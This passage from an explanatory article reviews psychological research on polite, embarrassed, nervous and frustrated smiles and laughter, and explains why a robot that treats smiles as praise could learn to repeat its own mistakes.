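# Smiles and laughter that do not signal approval, including reactions to robot failures

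## What a smile shows and what approval means

People smile and laugh when they are pleased, but also when they are embarrassed, frustrated, polite, or amused that something has gone wrong. Scholars have argued since the nineteenth century over what the face shows in each case. The argument now matters to engineers too, because some build robots and programs that adjust their behavior based on people's reactions.

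A household robot might drop a cup while carrying it to the table and make its owner laugh. If the robot's software detects the laugh and treats it as praise, it will give the drop a high score, making the robot slightly more likely to drop the next cup. The camera and the learning algorithm both worked in this case. The mistake was to infer from the laugh that the owner wanted the robot to do the same thing again.

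### Smiles and laughs as movements

Researchers who study faces try to describe a movement before they interpret it. Their standard tool is the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It divides visible facial movement into numbered action units (AUs), each corresponding to the contraction of one muscle or a small group of muscles. Trained coders watch a video and mark which units appear and how strongly. The codes describe a movement but do not indicate whether it expresses anything, as Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues point out in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of research on faces and emotion.

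The core of every smile is AU12, in which the zygomaticus major muscle pulls the corners of the lips up towards the cheekbones. Other muscles often join in, and *Dynamics Matter*, a study of how people recognise smiles, mentions a catalogue of 18 types that differ in appearance and in the situations that produce them. The most famous addition is AU6, in which the muscle around the eye raises the cheek and wrinkles the skin at the eye's outer corner. A smile that combines AU12 and AU6 is called a Duchenne smile, after Duchenne de Boulogne, the nineteenth-century neurologist who took it for the mark of real enjoyment. Researchers still dispute how well it indicates enjoyment.

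A laugh adds sound, in bursts of breath and voice. Laughing almost always comes with a smile, according to *Revisiting Darwin's comparisons between human and non-human primate facial signals*, but people often smile without laughing. A smile is also a normal way to greet someone, while a laugh usually is not.

### Approval

Approval, in the sense that matters to a learning robot, means that the person wants the robot to act that way again in the same situation. It is easy to confuse this with what the person feels.

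A smile can show happiness, enjoyment or affection without showing approval. An owner who has just had good news may keep smiling when their robot drops a cup. An owner may also find the drop very funny and still want the remaining cups to reach the table. People can be fond of a clumsy robot, and laugh at it fondly, while wishing it were less clumsy. People can also approve without smiling, as they probably do when a robot loads the dishwasher correctly for the hundredth time.

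Under the definition, the person decides what counts as good. A toddler who squeals for the robot to drop the cup again approves of the drop, even if the parents don't. A smile or laugh is non-approving when the person does not want the action repeated, as with the owner's laugh in the kitchen.

### From a smile to a reward

A robot that learns from reward receives a number after its actions, higher when things go well and lower when they go badly. It has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and it adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high numbers become more likely. The aim is to maximize the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less than immediate ones.

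In TAMER, a framework inspired by the clicker training of animals, a person deliberately gives numerical feedback by pressing buttons. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, set out to use what they call implicit feedback, meaning facial expressions, tone of voice, gestures and other reactions that people produce without meaning to teach. Such feedback is attractive because it takes the person no effort.

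Cui and colleagues formally model the person as having a reward function that the robot never observes. The robot observes only reactions, and the probability of each one depends on what the robot did, the hidden reward function, and anything else in the surroundings or the person that affects reactions. The robot has to infer the reward function from these reactions, and the score it gives an action is an inferred reward. Cui and colleagues note that this is difficult because a smile could mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration.

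A robot that scores every smile as praise skips this work. It relies, in effect, on an argument with four premises:

1. The face shows a smile.
2. The smile expresses a good feeling.
3. The feeling is about the robot's last action.
4. A good feeling about the action means that the person wants it repeated.

If all four hold, the person approves and a high reward is correct. The argument can fail at any of them.

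Even detecting a smile can be difficult for software. Barrett and colleagues report that automated FACS coding agreed with expert coders more than 90 percent of the time on well-lit, frontal, posed faces. In a 2017 contest on less controlled images, accuracy fell below 83 percent, and a zero-to-one score combining missed and false detections stayed below 0.65. Software may have improved since then, but detecting smiles is still harder in a kitchen than in a laboratory.

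The second premise fails for polite, embarrassed and frustrated smiles, because the person need not feel good. The third fails when the owner is smiling at a guest or a phone. It can also fail because of timing. Cui and colleagues observe that reactions lag behind an event by a variable delay and sometimes come before it, in anticipation, so even a sincere smile may be credited to the wrong action. When the owner is amused by a robot's mistake, the first three premises hold: the owner smiles, feels good, and feels good about what the robot just did. Only the fourth fails, which makes the error hard to detect by looking more closely at the face.

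### What faces do

How often the second premise holds depends on what smiles are for, which psychologists disagree about. Each of their main accounts affects how to interpret the owner's smile at a broken cup, though none was about failing robots.

Ekman holds that a small set of emotions, including happiness, each have a facial expression that shows the emotion and that people everywhere make and recognise. *Facial Expressions* (Ekman, 1999) reports that observers in 21 literate countries matched photographs of faces to emotion words from a short list, and in every country the majority agreed on which faces showed happiness. Ekman then went to the South Fore of Papua New Guinea, who had never seen a photograph or a film. He had a translator read them short stories and asked them to point to the face that fitted each one. They chose the same faces as people in the literate countries, except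 that they did not distinguish fear from surprise.

These studies examine what people think a face shows. A robot needs an estimate of how often people who make that face have the feeling viewers see in it, and agreement among viewers does not provide that estimate.

Ekman distinguishes several kinds of smile, only one of which goes with enjoyment. When the anthropologist Ray Birdwhistell objected that some of his subjects smiled in unpleasant surroundings, Ekman replied that he had lumped these kinds together. Ekman, Richard Davidson and Friesen had tested the distinction in *The Duchenne smile* (1990). People watched pleasant and unpleasant films alone while the researchers recorded their faces, brain activity and reports of what they felt. Duchenne smiles were more frequent during the pleasant films and went with reports of positive emotion. Other smiles showed neither pattern. This school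 explains smiles without joy by display rules, learned habits about when to show, hide or fake a feeling.

On Ekman's account, an owner who is only annoyed about the cup may still smile out of good manners, but with the lips alone. If the cheeks rise too, the owner is probably enjoying something. That would support the second premise for one kind of smile, but not the fourth, since the owner may be enjoying the accident. Later members of the school have also relaxed its claims about the face. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they look to the voice, gaze, head movements and touch as well.

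Alan Fridlund rejects the idea of a read-out altogether. His behavioral ecology view grew out of biologists' work on animal signals, and it treats a facial display as a sign of what the displayer may do next, which changes what the other party does. Crivelli and Fridlund (2018) compare the two views in *Facial Displays Are Tools for Social Influence*. The Ekman tradition lists smiling as happiness, while they list it as a way to get someone to play or be friendly. They also object that their opponents invoke display rules only when the data depart from the predicted expression.

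In one observational study, bowlers smiled when they turned to face their friends, not when they made a strike. Winning judo fighters behaved similarly. Barrett and colleagues report that 8 of 55 winners in one field study and 25 of 119 in another produced a Duchenne smile. Interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

One objection is that people make faces when they are alone. Crivelli and Fridlund answer that people alone still have an audience in mind, and they cite experiments in which people smiled differently depending on whether they believed a friend was watching the same material elsewhere. This answer has some support, but if an imagined friend can count as the audience, no solitary smile can refute the theory on its own.

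If this view is right, the owner's smile depends heavily on who is there. The owner should smile more with a guest in the kitchen, perhaps to get the guest to treat the accident as a joke. The robot could be the audience too, since people make faces at computers that crash and at soda machines that keep their change. Such a smile shows how the owner wants the next few seconds to go, and only indirectly whether the owner would want the robot to drop another cup. Crivelli and Fridlund still see some use for faces in robotics. They describe with approval a project in which people taught a robot the names of objects. Software fitted to each person distinguished the displays that followed the robot's successes from those that followed its failures about as well as human viewers could. The researchers took the labels "success" and "failure" from the lesson itself rather than from a theory of what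 a smile means.

A third account also holds that smiles serve social purposes, and it sorts them by purpose. Paula Niedenthal and colleagues proposed it in *The Simulation of Smiles (SIMS) model* (2010). Reward smiles communicate pleasure and reward the person who caused it, affiliative smiles reassure and maintain bonds, and dominance smiles assert status. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison article, Niedenthal paraphrased the reward smile as "Thanks, I like this" and the dominance smile as "Hey, I'm in charge here". *Towards a social functional account of laughter* extends the scheme to laughs and rejects the assumption that a "true" laugh means amusement.

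Sauter and Levinson (2010) objected that nobody had established that viewers can tell the three smiles apart. Rychlowska, Jack and colleagues (2017), in *Functional Smiles*, tested this with computer-generated faces. They had 43 American students each sort 2,400 short animations into reward, affiliative, dominance or "neutral/other". Each animation combined AU12, on one or both sides of the face, with one to four other movements chosen at random. The researchers then built a model of each smile from the movements that went with each answer. The reward smile was symmetrical, with raised eyebrows. The affiliative smile was also symmetrical but had pressed lips, and the dominance smile was lopsided, with a wrinkled nose and a raised upper lip.

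A new group of viewers then judged whether a given label fitted a given animation. Their sensitivity, on a scale where zero means guessing, was 0.81 for reward smiles, 0.77 for dominance smiles and 0.38 for affiliative smiles. An unbiased judge with those scores would be correct about 66, 65 and 58 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Most errors came from confusing affiliative and reward smiles. This partly answers Sauter and Levinson's doubt, since people can pick out a sneering smile but are poor at telling a reassuring smile from a delighted one.

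When a robot drops a cup, its owner could respond with any of the three smiles. The owner may enjoy the spectacle, want to reassure a startled guest that no harm is done, or feel superior to a machine that cannot hold a cup. The two smiles that viewers confuse are a particular problem for a robot, because a considerate person offers reassurance after a failure. The students' version of the dominance smile included AU6, so a program that looked for AU12 and AU6 together could mistake scorn for enjoyment. The models show what American students expect these smiles to look like, and smiles in real kitchens may not fit those patterns as neatly.

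Barrett and colleagues set the theories aside and ask how strongly facial expressions are linked to emotions. Inferring happiness from a smile is what they call a reverse inference, an estimate of the probability that a person is happy given that the person smiles. That differs from the probability that a happy person smiles. If everyone smiled, happy or not, a smile would be no evidence of happiness. They therefore require reliability (people in the emotional state usually make the face) and specificity (people in other states seldom make it). They also require that the link hold across situations and cultures, and that there be good independent grounds for saying the person was in that state.

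The evidence for reliability is weak by these standards. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) pooled studies of six emotions, including happiness. The average effect size for an emotion occurring with its full predicted expression was 0.13, or 0.23 when partial expressions counted. The correlation between how strongly people felt and how strongly their faces moved averaged 0.30. Some psychologists argue that effects of this size are large for their field and show that the link is real. Both readings can be right, because the link may be strong enough to support a theory but too weak for a robot to infer what one person felt about one cup.

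Happiness may be easier to identify than most emotions. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, actors posed for detailed scenarios, and happiness was one of only three emotions out of 13 that they portrayed with even moderate reliability and specificity. But actors are trying to show a feeling, and an owner looking at broken china may be trying to hide one.

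There is much less evidence on specificity. Barrett and colleagues found that most studies do not report how often people make a face when the matching emotion is absent. A robot needs a similar number, which is how often people smile after an action they did not want. On the review's reading of the evidence, a smile at a dropped cup is not unusual, and its meaning depends far more on the person and the situation than on the shape of the mouth.

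## Polite, embarrassed and nervous smiles and laughter

Much of the smiling that a camera would record in the kitchen has little to do with the robot. The owner may smile because a guest has caught their eye, or because they feel foolish in front of that guest. For such smiles, the second premise (that the owner feels good) or the third (that the feeling is linked to the robot's last action) is false, and often both are.

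### Polite and sociable smiles

People give a polite smile because the encounter calls for it, such as when they accept a present or hear a story for the second time. They may be enjoying the encounter or wishing it would end.

Ambadar, Cohn and Reed (2008), in *All Smiles are Not Created Equal*, measured what such smiles look like. They used film of people who had come to a laboratory to pose facial expressions and, between poses, looked at the experimenter and smiled. Judges sorted 122 of these smiles as amused, polite, embarrassed, nervous or something else. Their answers pointed clearly enough to one kind for only 53 smiles. The polite-looking smiles were smaller and shorter than the amused-looking ones, and they formed and faded more slowly. They were also less likely to include an open mouth or AU6, the raised cheek. Like Ekman's photographs, these results show only how viewers interpret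 a face.

Sociable smiles depend heavily on company. Kraut and Johnston (1979), in *Social and emotional messages of smiling*, observed bowlers over 1,793 balls, then compared smiles at the pins with smiles at friends over another 166. The bowlers were about ten times as likely to smile while interacting with someone. The researchers also observed 3,726 faces at an ice hockey game and 663 pedestrians. The pedestrians were much more likely to smile when talking, but good weather made only a slight difference.

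Even a pleasure much greater than a good roll may not produce a smile on its own. In 1995, Fernández-Dols and Ruiz-Belda studied Olympic gold medalists during the award ceremony. Crivelli, Carrera and Fernández-Dols (2014) summarize the results in *Are smiles a sign of happiness?* The winners smiled up to 76 percent of the time while receiving their medals and greeting the crowd, but only 10 percent of the time while waiting behind the podium and 3 percent during the national anthem. Some of them later recalled being about as happy in the quiet periods as in the sociable ones.

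Athletes know they are supposed to look solemn during the anthem, so the wait behind the podium, where no such rule obviously applies, is a better test. In 2003 Ruiz-Belda and colleagues filmed bowlers who had just made a strike and soccer fans whose team had just scored, so that everyone on film had a reason to be pleased. They found a gap as wide as the earlier one.

| People observed | Study | Smiling while interacting | Smiling while not interacting |
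|---|---|---|---|
| Bowlers | Kraut and Johnston | 42% | 4% |
| Hockey fans | Kraut and Johnston | 27% | 12% |
| Pedestrians | Kraut and Johnston | 62% | 12% |
| Olympic gold medalists | Fernández-Dols and Ruiz-Belda | up to 76% of the time | 3% to 10% of the time |
| Bowlers after a strike | Ruiz-Belda and colleagues | 78% | 9% |
| Soccer fans after a goal | Ruiz-Belda and colleagues | 70% | 7% |

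In photographs from the judo competition at the Athens Olympics, Matsumoto and Willingham found Duchenne smiles on 29 of 40 fighters who had just won a medal match. They argued that the first expression after a victory comes too early for the audience to influence it. Crivelli and colleagues reply that a sports photographer's still pictures are an unsystematic sample and do not separate moments of interaction from other moments. In the first of their two studies of judo winners, every Duchenne smile appeared while the winner was gesturing to the audience.

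That result also has a weakness. Crivelli and colleagues counted signs of triumph as interaction if the fighter made them facing the audience, but a fighter who throws up both arms may be very happy as well as interacting with the audience.

### Smiling at someone who is not there

Field studies cannot easily separate company from the pleasure of having company. Fridlund (1991), in *Sociality of Solitary Smiling*, tried to do so in a laboratory. He showed 64 students thirteen minutes of film chosen to make them smile, with babies, a dog, sea otters and a comedy sketch. Sixteen students came alone and watched alone. The other 48 each brought a friend, and Fridlund divided them into three equal groups:

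- The first group watched alone, believing that the friend was taking a psychological test nearby.
- The second also watched alone, believing that the friend was watching the same film in another room.
- The third watched with the friend in the next seat, under instructions not to talk or look at each other.

Fridlund used electrodes on the students' cheeks to measure the activity of the muscle that pulls up the lip corners. He told them that the electrodes on their heads and faces picked up brain waves, and none of them guessed that he was studying the effect of company.

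Students who believed that a friend was watching elsewhere smiled much more than those who had come alone, although students in both groups sat alone in the room. Fridlund reports muscle activity in logarithms, which convert to increases of about 80 percent on the left cheek and 30 percent on the right. Having the friend in the next seat added almost nothing to that. Students who thought their friend was taking a test fell between the first two groups on the left cheek and matched the solitary group on the right. Fridlund is cautious about this test group because its differences from the other two could be due to chance.

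Reported happiness did not follow the same pattern. On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 58 for people who had come alone, 61 for those with a friend at a test, 54 for those with a friend watching elsewhere and 65 for those with a friend beside them. These differences, too, could be due to chance, but the group with the lowest average happiness smiled about as much as the group with the highest.

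Fridlund then described the experiment to 24 undergraduates and five graduate students who specialized in faces and emotion, and asked them to predict the results. Both groups expected smiling and happiness to rise together, and both underestimated the effect of an absent friend. One undergraduate wrote, "Naturally, happier people smile more". An engineer who programs a robot to treat smiles as praise relies on the same intuition.

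*An Audience Effect on Smile Production in 10-Month-Old Infants* reports that babies' smiling already depends on whether they have an audience, and it found no sign that emotion explained the difference. Babies this young are unlikely to have learned to smile out of politeness.

### Whether an audience only amplifies a feeling

Nearly all of these numbers are consistent with the view that smiles express happiness. On this view, the bowler is already pleased with the strike, and turning to friends lets the pleasure show and amplifies it.

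Several results are consistent with this. Kraut and Johnston found that hockey fans smiled after events that favored their team as well as when they were socially involved. In Crivelli and colleagues' first study, 7 of 26 judo fighters who had won a medal gave a Duchenne smile, compared with 1 of 29 who had won only a preliminary match. The medal winners presumably felt more because more was at stake. Frank, Ekman and Friesen (1993) filmed women watching pleasant films alone and taking part in a social interaction. In both settings, smiles of enjoyment were smoother and more consistent in length than other smiles, which suggests that they remain smiles of enjoyment when other people are present.

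Fridlund's experiment gives the reply mixed support. If an audience amplifies happiness, happiness and smiling should be most closely linked in company, and the link was indeed strongest among students who sat beside a friend. But students who thought their friend was watching elsewhere smiled just as much, and their smiling had no visible connection to how happy they were. With 16 people in each group, either result could be due to chance. Fridlund accepts that happiness may have contributed equally to the smiles in all four groups, since they reported being about equally happy.

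Amplification therefore seems to explain many sociable smiles reasonably well, though probably not all. But even when a smile reflects real pleasure with the robot, the number of people present can affect the robot's score more than the pleasure does. Suppose the owner is equally pleased with two things the robot does, one on a quiet morning and one during a dinner party. The owner smiles more at the party, so a robot that scores smiles will rate the second action higher. It will also tend to undervalue whatever it does for people who live alone.

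A polite smile is harder to recognize when it is meant for the robot itself. Suppose a robot brings coffee to an owner who asked for tea, and the owner looks straight at it, smiles and says thank you. The owner is being polite and would still have preferred tea, but neither the timing nor the direction of the smile shows this. The second premise fails here, and a robot that checked only where the owner was looking would not detect the problem.

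### Embarrassed smiles

Embarrassment is the discomfort of having done something awkward in front of others, and people often smile as part of a longer display of it. Keltner described this display in *Signs of appeasement* (1995), a set of five studies, and the textbook chapter *Negative Self-Conscious Emotions* reproduces his second-by-second illustration. The person looks down during the first second. At about two seconds, the person's gaze shifts about, their head starts to turn away, and they begin to hold back a smile, for instance by pressing their lips together. The smile appears at about three seconds. The eyes stay down and the head stays turned until about five seconds.

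Keltner found that the display of embarrassment differed from that of amusement and coincided with people's own reports of embarrassment. Observers could also identify it in film of spontaneous reactions, but they did so more accurately when the embarrassed person was a woman or an African American. Labels supplied by human viewers may therefore be less accurate for some groups than for others, which is a problem if they are used to train software.

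The order of events matters because a smile detector would pick out only the middle of the sequence. A single frame from the third second contains AU12, but most of the evidence against enjoyment is in the seconds before and after it. Ambadar and colleagues found something similar. Smiles that looked embarrassed or nervous, which they treated as one class, came with more forward head tilt than amused-looking smiles and vanished faster. They included AU6 less often, but some did include it, as did some polite-looking smiles, so a raised cheek does not rule out embarrassment. An attempt to hold back the smile does not prove embarrassment either, since people also try to keep a straight face when they are amused.

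Embarrassed smiles may be a form of appeasement. Keltner, Young and Buswell (1997) class embarrassment itself this way, as behavior that placates others after someone has broken a social rule. Kraut points out in *Why Bowlers Smile* that other primates bare their teeth to one another to show appeasement and affiliation, and he sees human smiling in company as related to that display. If this is right, embarrassed smiles should cluster around mistakes, because they signal that something has gone wrong and that the person knows it.

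An owner can be embarrassed by a robot's mistake as well as by their own. Suppose the owner tells the robot to greet the guests, and it greets the coat stand. The owner looks down, presses their lips together, smiles and turns away. The feeling is unpleasant, so the second premise fails. The third is at least doubtful, because the owner may be thinking mainly about how they look to the guests, or whether they gave the command badly.

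Now suppose the robot fetches an ointment its owner asked for, then holds it up and reads the label aloud in front of a visitor. The owner gives the same embarrassed smile. They may well want the robot to fetch the ointment again, but without the announcement. So embarrassment is not a reliable sign of disapproval either. It shows that the person feels exposed, and the robot would need other evidence to work out which part of its behavior, if any, to change.

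### Nervous laughter

A nervous laugh is one that a person gives under strain, without finding anything funny. The best-known record of it is Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963). Milgram told 40 men that they were helping with memory research. Each man acted as "teacher" and had to give a "learner" in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and going up one step each time to a maximum of 450. The learner was an accomplice and the shocks were fake, but almost all the men believed they were real. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall. When a man hesitated, an experimenter standing by told him to go on, and 26 of the 40 continued to 450 volts.

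Fourteen of the men showed clear nervous laughter and smiling. Fourteen men also refused to finish, but Milgram does not say how many men were in both groups. Three men had what he calls uncontrollable seizures of laughter, and he had to stop one session because a 46-year-old encyclopedia salesman was convulsing violently. In interviews afterwards, the men took pains to explain that they had not enjoyed shocking the victim.

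Milgram's participants had an obvious reason to deny that they enjoyed giving the shocks, since few people would admit to it. But their other behavior supports the denial. They commonly sweated, trembled, stuttered, groaned and dug their fingernails into their skin, and many condemned what they were doing even as they did it. Milgram had no explanation for the laughter, which he called "entirely out of place, even bizarre".

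Milgram's notes record that the men laughed but do not describe the movements of individual facial muscles, so we cannot tell from them whether a nervous smile differs in shape from a happy one. He reports that signs of nervousness in general were most marked when the men gave the stronger shocks. A program that scored the men's faces after each shock could therefore have concluded that some of them wanted to continue to the next one.

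Few people will ever be under that much strain because of a household robot, but milder versions are easy to imagine. For example, a robot swings a full kettle past its owner's arm, and the owner steps back and laughs. The laugh follows the action at once and is plainly about it, so the third premise holds. The second fails because the feeling is fear, or relief at not being scalded. Relief makes this a hard case because it is pleasant. The owner may truthfully report feeling good a moment later, but would still not want the kettle to come that close again.

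### Laughter in ordinary talk

Most laughter occurs without strain or a joke. In 1993 Provine, a researcher at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, published a study of 1,200 episodes of laughter that he and his assistants had observed in public places. They noted what people had said just before each episode. Fewer than one in five episodes followed anything resembling an attempt at humor. Deseret News' *Here is a sampling of knee slappers to jump-start your day* quotes some of the other lines, including "I see your point" and "It must be nice."

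The share of laughter that follows something amusing to those present could be higher than Provine's count, because an observer who doesn't know the speakers will miss some jokes. "Look! It's Andre", another line on the newspaper's list, may have been very funny to people who knew Andre. But private jokes seem unlikely to account for most of the rest of the laughter.

Provine found that speakers laughed more than their listeners, especially when the speaker was a woman. Listeners of both sexes laughed more when the speaker was a man. Someone who instructs a robot aloud is a speaker, and may laugh at the end of a sentence regardless of what the robot has just done. If Provine's pattern carries over to people talking to machines, a robot that counts laughs as praise would also record more praise from women than from men for the same work.

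Provine also claimed that laughter punctuates speech, falling in the pauses at the ends of phrases and seldom interrupting them. *Hillary Clinton's laughter in media interviews* tested this on four television and two radio interviews and found a different pattern. Clinton laughed mostly while her interviewers were speaking, and the topic that most often made her laugh was her own possible run for president. A politician fending off a question is not a typical speaker, but both findings tie the timing of a laugh to the conversation. A robot working nearby would detect only that somebody laughed shortly after it moved.

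People also laugh when they describe their problems. In *On the organization of laughter in talk about troubles*, Jefferson (1984) examined recorded conversations and noticed that the person describing a problem often laughs while the listener does not. *Laughter as a means to downplay*, a page from Samtalegrammatik, a Danish resource on the grammar of conversation, gives an example. Lisbeth says that a treatment had been helping her but that her money ran out, and she laughs as she finishes the sentence. Lars answers "yes" without laughing.

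Jefferson calls the teller's attitude troubles-resistant and the listener's troubles-receptive. Lisbeth's laughter shows that she is coping, and Lars's lack of laughter shows that he takes her trouble seriously. He understands from her words that she is not amused. A system that had only her laughter to go on would mistake it for amusement.

When a robot drops a cup, its owner could easily turn to a guest, say "That's the third one this week", and laugh. The laugh comes right after a remark about the robot's last action, but the remark is a complaint, and the laugh makes it easier for the guest to hear.

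### In front of an experimenter

Researchers who want a robot to learn from faces usually begin by inviting people to a laboratory to teach it something. The participants' situation resembles that of Milgram's participants in some respects, though far less is at stake. They have to teach a pupil that makes mistakes while being watched by someone who seems to know how the session should go. A participant who smiles when the robot makes a mistake could be smiling for any of several reasons.

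A participant's smile after a robot's mistake could be meant for the experimenter. The participant might look up to check whether the mistake was supposed to happen, meet the experimenter's eye and smile. Ambadar and colleagues studied only smiles that people gave while looking at an experimenter between tasks, and judges saw politeness, embarrassment and nervousness in them as well as amusement.

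Participants may smile because they are embarrassed by their own performance. When the robot fails, they may suspect that their teaching was at fault and smile to apologize to the experimenter. These smiles would be a worse problem for the robot than polite ones, because they follow mistakes, and a robot that takes them for praise will learn to repeat those mistakes. Polite smiles may follow any action, good or bad, so they mostly add noise.

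The participant may also smile or laugh because they are uneasy about being filmed, or laugh at the end of their own sentence, such as "Okay, let's try that again." Some smiles will be directed at the robot, to greet it or to encourage it when it seems to be struggling to learn. Even these smiles would be more about the next attempt than the last one.

Sending the experimenter out of the room should prevent some of these smiles and laughs, but not all of them. People using a robot have laughed less when no experimenter was visible. However, Fridlund doubted that anyone alone in a psychology laboratory feels sure of being unobserved, and he suggested that the experimenter and the recording equipment may have served as an audience even for the students who were alone in his study. A robot that learns from faces needs a camera pointed at the participant, so the camera has to stay when the experimenter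 leaves.

A robot that learned in the laboratory how much smiling to expect will then be used in a home where, on most days, nobody else is watching. Its owner may smile much less at the same actions because there is no audience, and the robot could wrongly treat this as disapproval.

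## Smiles of frustration

People feel frustrated when something keeps them from a goal, and some smile while frustrated. Suppose an owner asks a robot to put the plates away. The robot asks which cupboard to use, the owner answers, and the robot asks again. After the fourth repetition, the owner smiles. The owner is smiling at what the robot just did but feels bad, so the second premise fails.

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab set out to record smiles of frustration. *Acted vs. natural frustration and delight* (Hoque and Picard, 2011) compares acted frustration with real frustration. *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles* (Hoque, McDuff and Picard, 2012) uses the same recordings to study how the smiles develop over time.

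### Acted and natural frustration

The actors were 15 employees of a large company, aged 25 to 40. Each sat alone in a room and talked to a character called Sam on a computer screen while a webcam filmed them. Sam asked them to describe one of their most frustrating experiences and then one of their most delightful, and encouraged them to show each feeling in their face and voice.

To study natural frustration, the researchers recruited 27 MIT graduate students, who believed they were testing a web form. Each student was alone in the room and had been told to stay until the confirmation screen appeared. The form had ten biographical questions and a large timer in the middle of the screen. The researchers also displayed a made-up claim that 94.5 percent of earlier participants had finished in under two minutes.

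The first attempt ended in an error message about the format of the date and time, which the form had not specified. The second ended in a message that the "About Me" answer was shorter than 500 characters. According to MIT News' *Is that smile real or fake?* (2012), pressing "submit" also deleted everything the student had typed. The two papers don't mention the deletion, but they do say that the researchers disabled copying so that nobody could carry text from one screen to the next, which suggests that the form did come back empty.

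After the third attempt, the program showed the student a CAPTCHA, a puzzle of distorted letters that websites use to block bots. The researchers had picked puzzles that were nearly impossible, and the program rejected every answer. It then asked the student to look at the camera and explain why they had not finished in two minutes, unlike most people. Finally, it played a video of a baby laughing uncontrollably and asked for a funny story from the student's past.

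The researchers dropped the data from three students who guessed that the form was meant to annoy them, which left 24 clips of frustration. They had 21 clips of delight because four students could not think of a funny story and two said they were too frustrated to tell one.

Close to 90 percent of the students who were really frustrated smiled, although they reported afterwards that a form had frustrated them significantly. When people acted frustrated, close to 90 percent did not smile.

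### What the 90 percent covers

The figure for the students comes from clips in which they explained their failure to the camera for a little over 30 seconds on average, rather than from the minutes they spent on the form. It measures how many students smiled, regardless of how long, and some began with a big smile and then hardly smiled again. With only 24 people, the true rate among similar students could plausibly be as low as 70 percent.

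The two papers also don't report how many students smiled before they saw the form, when they talked to the camera about their regular activities. Many could have, because people in a pilot study often laughed out of embarrassment when they first had to address the camera. The researchers added a warm-up question for this reason. The result is therefore good evidence that people can smile while frustrated, but weaker evidence that frustration makes them smile.

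Almost all the students also smiled when they were delighted, so whether a student smiled was very little help in telling delight from frustration. A robot that treats smiles as praise could therefore mistake frustration for approval.

Other differences between the actors and the students may also have contributed to the gap. The two groups were different people, and the actors were remembering an old frustration while the students had just been through one. Acting may explain most of the gap, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from the effects of these differences.

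### How the two kinds of smile differ

Hoque and colleagues then looked at students' smiles while they were working on the form or watching the baby, and not talking to the camera. Many students had moved out of view, which left 34 smiles. Software scored the intensity of each smile from 0 to 100 in every video frame. Ten people who did not know the study's purpose watched the clips without sound and judged whether each student was happy or frustrated. The researchers also trained several programs to make the same judgment.

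| | Smiles at the form | Smiles at the baby video |
|---|---|---|
| Number of smiles | 20 | 14 |
| Average length | 7.5 seconds | 13.8 seconds |
| Average intensity | 47 | 76 |
| Human viewers correct | 54% | 84% |
| Best program correct | 100% | 91% |

MIT News reports that happy smiles often built up gradually, while frustrated smiles appeared quickly and faded fast. But when Hoque and Picard plotted the smiles of eight students as they talked to the camera, one student smiled in much the same way in both states.

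The researchers describe the viewers' performance on frustrated smiles as below chance, because 59 percent of the clips showed frustration. That baseline is debatable, since someone tossing a coin would identify half of the frustrated smiles correctly. But the viewers did badly by any measure. Their scores imply that about 44 percent of the smiles they called delighted came from frustrated students.

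Still pictures were no easier to classify. Hoque and Picard showed 12 people eight photographs of smiling students, half of them frustrated, and nobody sorted more than four correctly. A rule that treats AU12 with AU6 as delight would have labeled all eight as delighted. This is some evidence against Ekman's view that raised cheeks distinguish smiles of enjoyment from other smiles, though eight pictures are far too few to refute it.

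The best program split each smile into one-second pieces and kept them in order, so it could use the way the smile rose and fell. It classified 92 percent of the smiles correctly. A version that averaged the pieces, losing their order, classified 85 percent correctly. Answering "frustrated" every time would have been correct for 59 percent.

These scores probably overstate the programs' accuracy. The researchers tested each clip on a program trained on the other clips. The 34 smiles came from at most 27 students, so some students contributed more than one. A program could therefore have been tested on a student whose other smiles were in its training data. Hoque and colleagues warn that this kind of test can give optimistic results.

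A bigger problem is that the form and the video differ in more than the emotion they produce. Someone filling in the form has to read and type against a clock, while someone watching the video has nothing else to do, and the baby in it keeps laughing. Both differences could make smiles at the video longer and stronger. The best program could also detect length directly, because it padded shorter clips with zeros to equal length. It may have learned partly to distinguish people watching a video from people who were busy.

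A fairer test would compare smiles during the same task, for example when a form rejects an answer and when it unexpectedly accepts one. Until then, smile timing is a promising cue for robots, but these 34 smiles do not show that it would work in a kitchen.

### Why acted faces hide the problem

Hoque and Picard also trained five kinds of program to sort the clips of people talking into frustrated, delighted and neutral, using face and voice. On the acted clips, the best program was right 88 percent of the time and the five averaged 82 percent. On the natural clips, the best was right 48 percent of the time and the five averaged 42 percent. Answering "neutral" every time would have scored 38 percent on the natural clips.

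An engineer who had only the acted clips would conclude from the first set of scores that the problem was nearly solved. People who act frustration usually don't smile, presumably because they don't think of smiling as part of being frustrated. A program trained on their faces can therefore learn that a smiling person is not frustrated. Testing it on more acted clips won't reveal the mistake, because those clips also contain hardly any frustrated smiles. The mistake shows up only when the program is used on people who are really frustrated.

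When Hoque and colleagues wrote, acted faces were common in the collections researchers used. They report that 87 percent of the material in one public collection, MMI, was acted. Bartlett (2006) notes that spontaneous expressions differ from posed ones in both the muscles involved and the timing, so relying on acted faces is a problem for studying other expressions as well as frustration.

Filming real reactions and having viewers label them solves only part of the problem, because viewers tend to share the actors' idea of what frustration looks like. Short clips also make the labels less reliable. Hoque, Kaliouby and Picard (2009) studied film of people using a tutoring program. Viewers who watched the whole 30 minutes agreed well about when someone was frustrated, delighted or bored, but agreement dropped below chance for eight-second clips. The average frustrated smile at the web form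 lasted about that long. A label is more trustworthy if it comes from the person on film or from a record of what had just happened to them.

### Tutors, quizzes and cars

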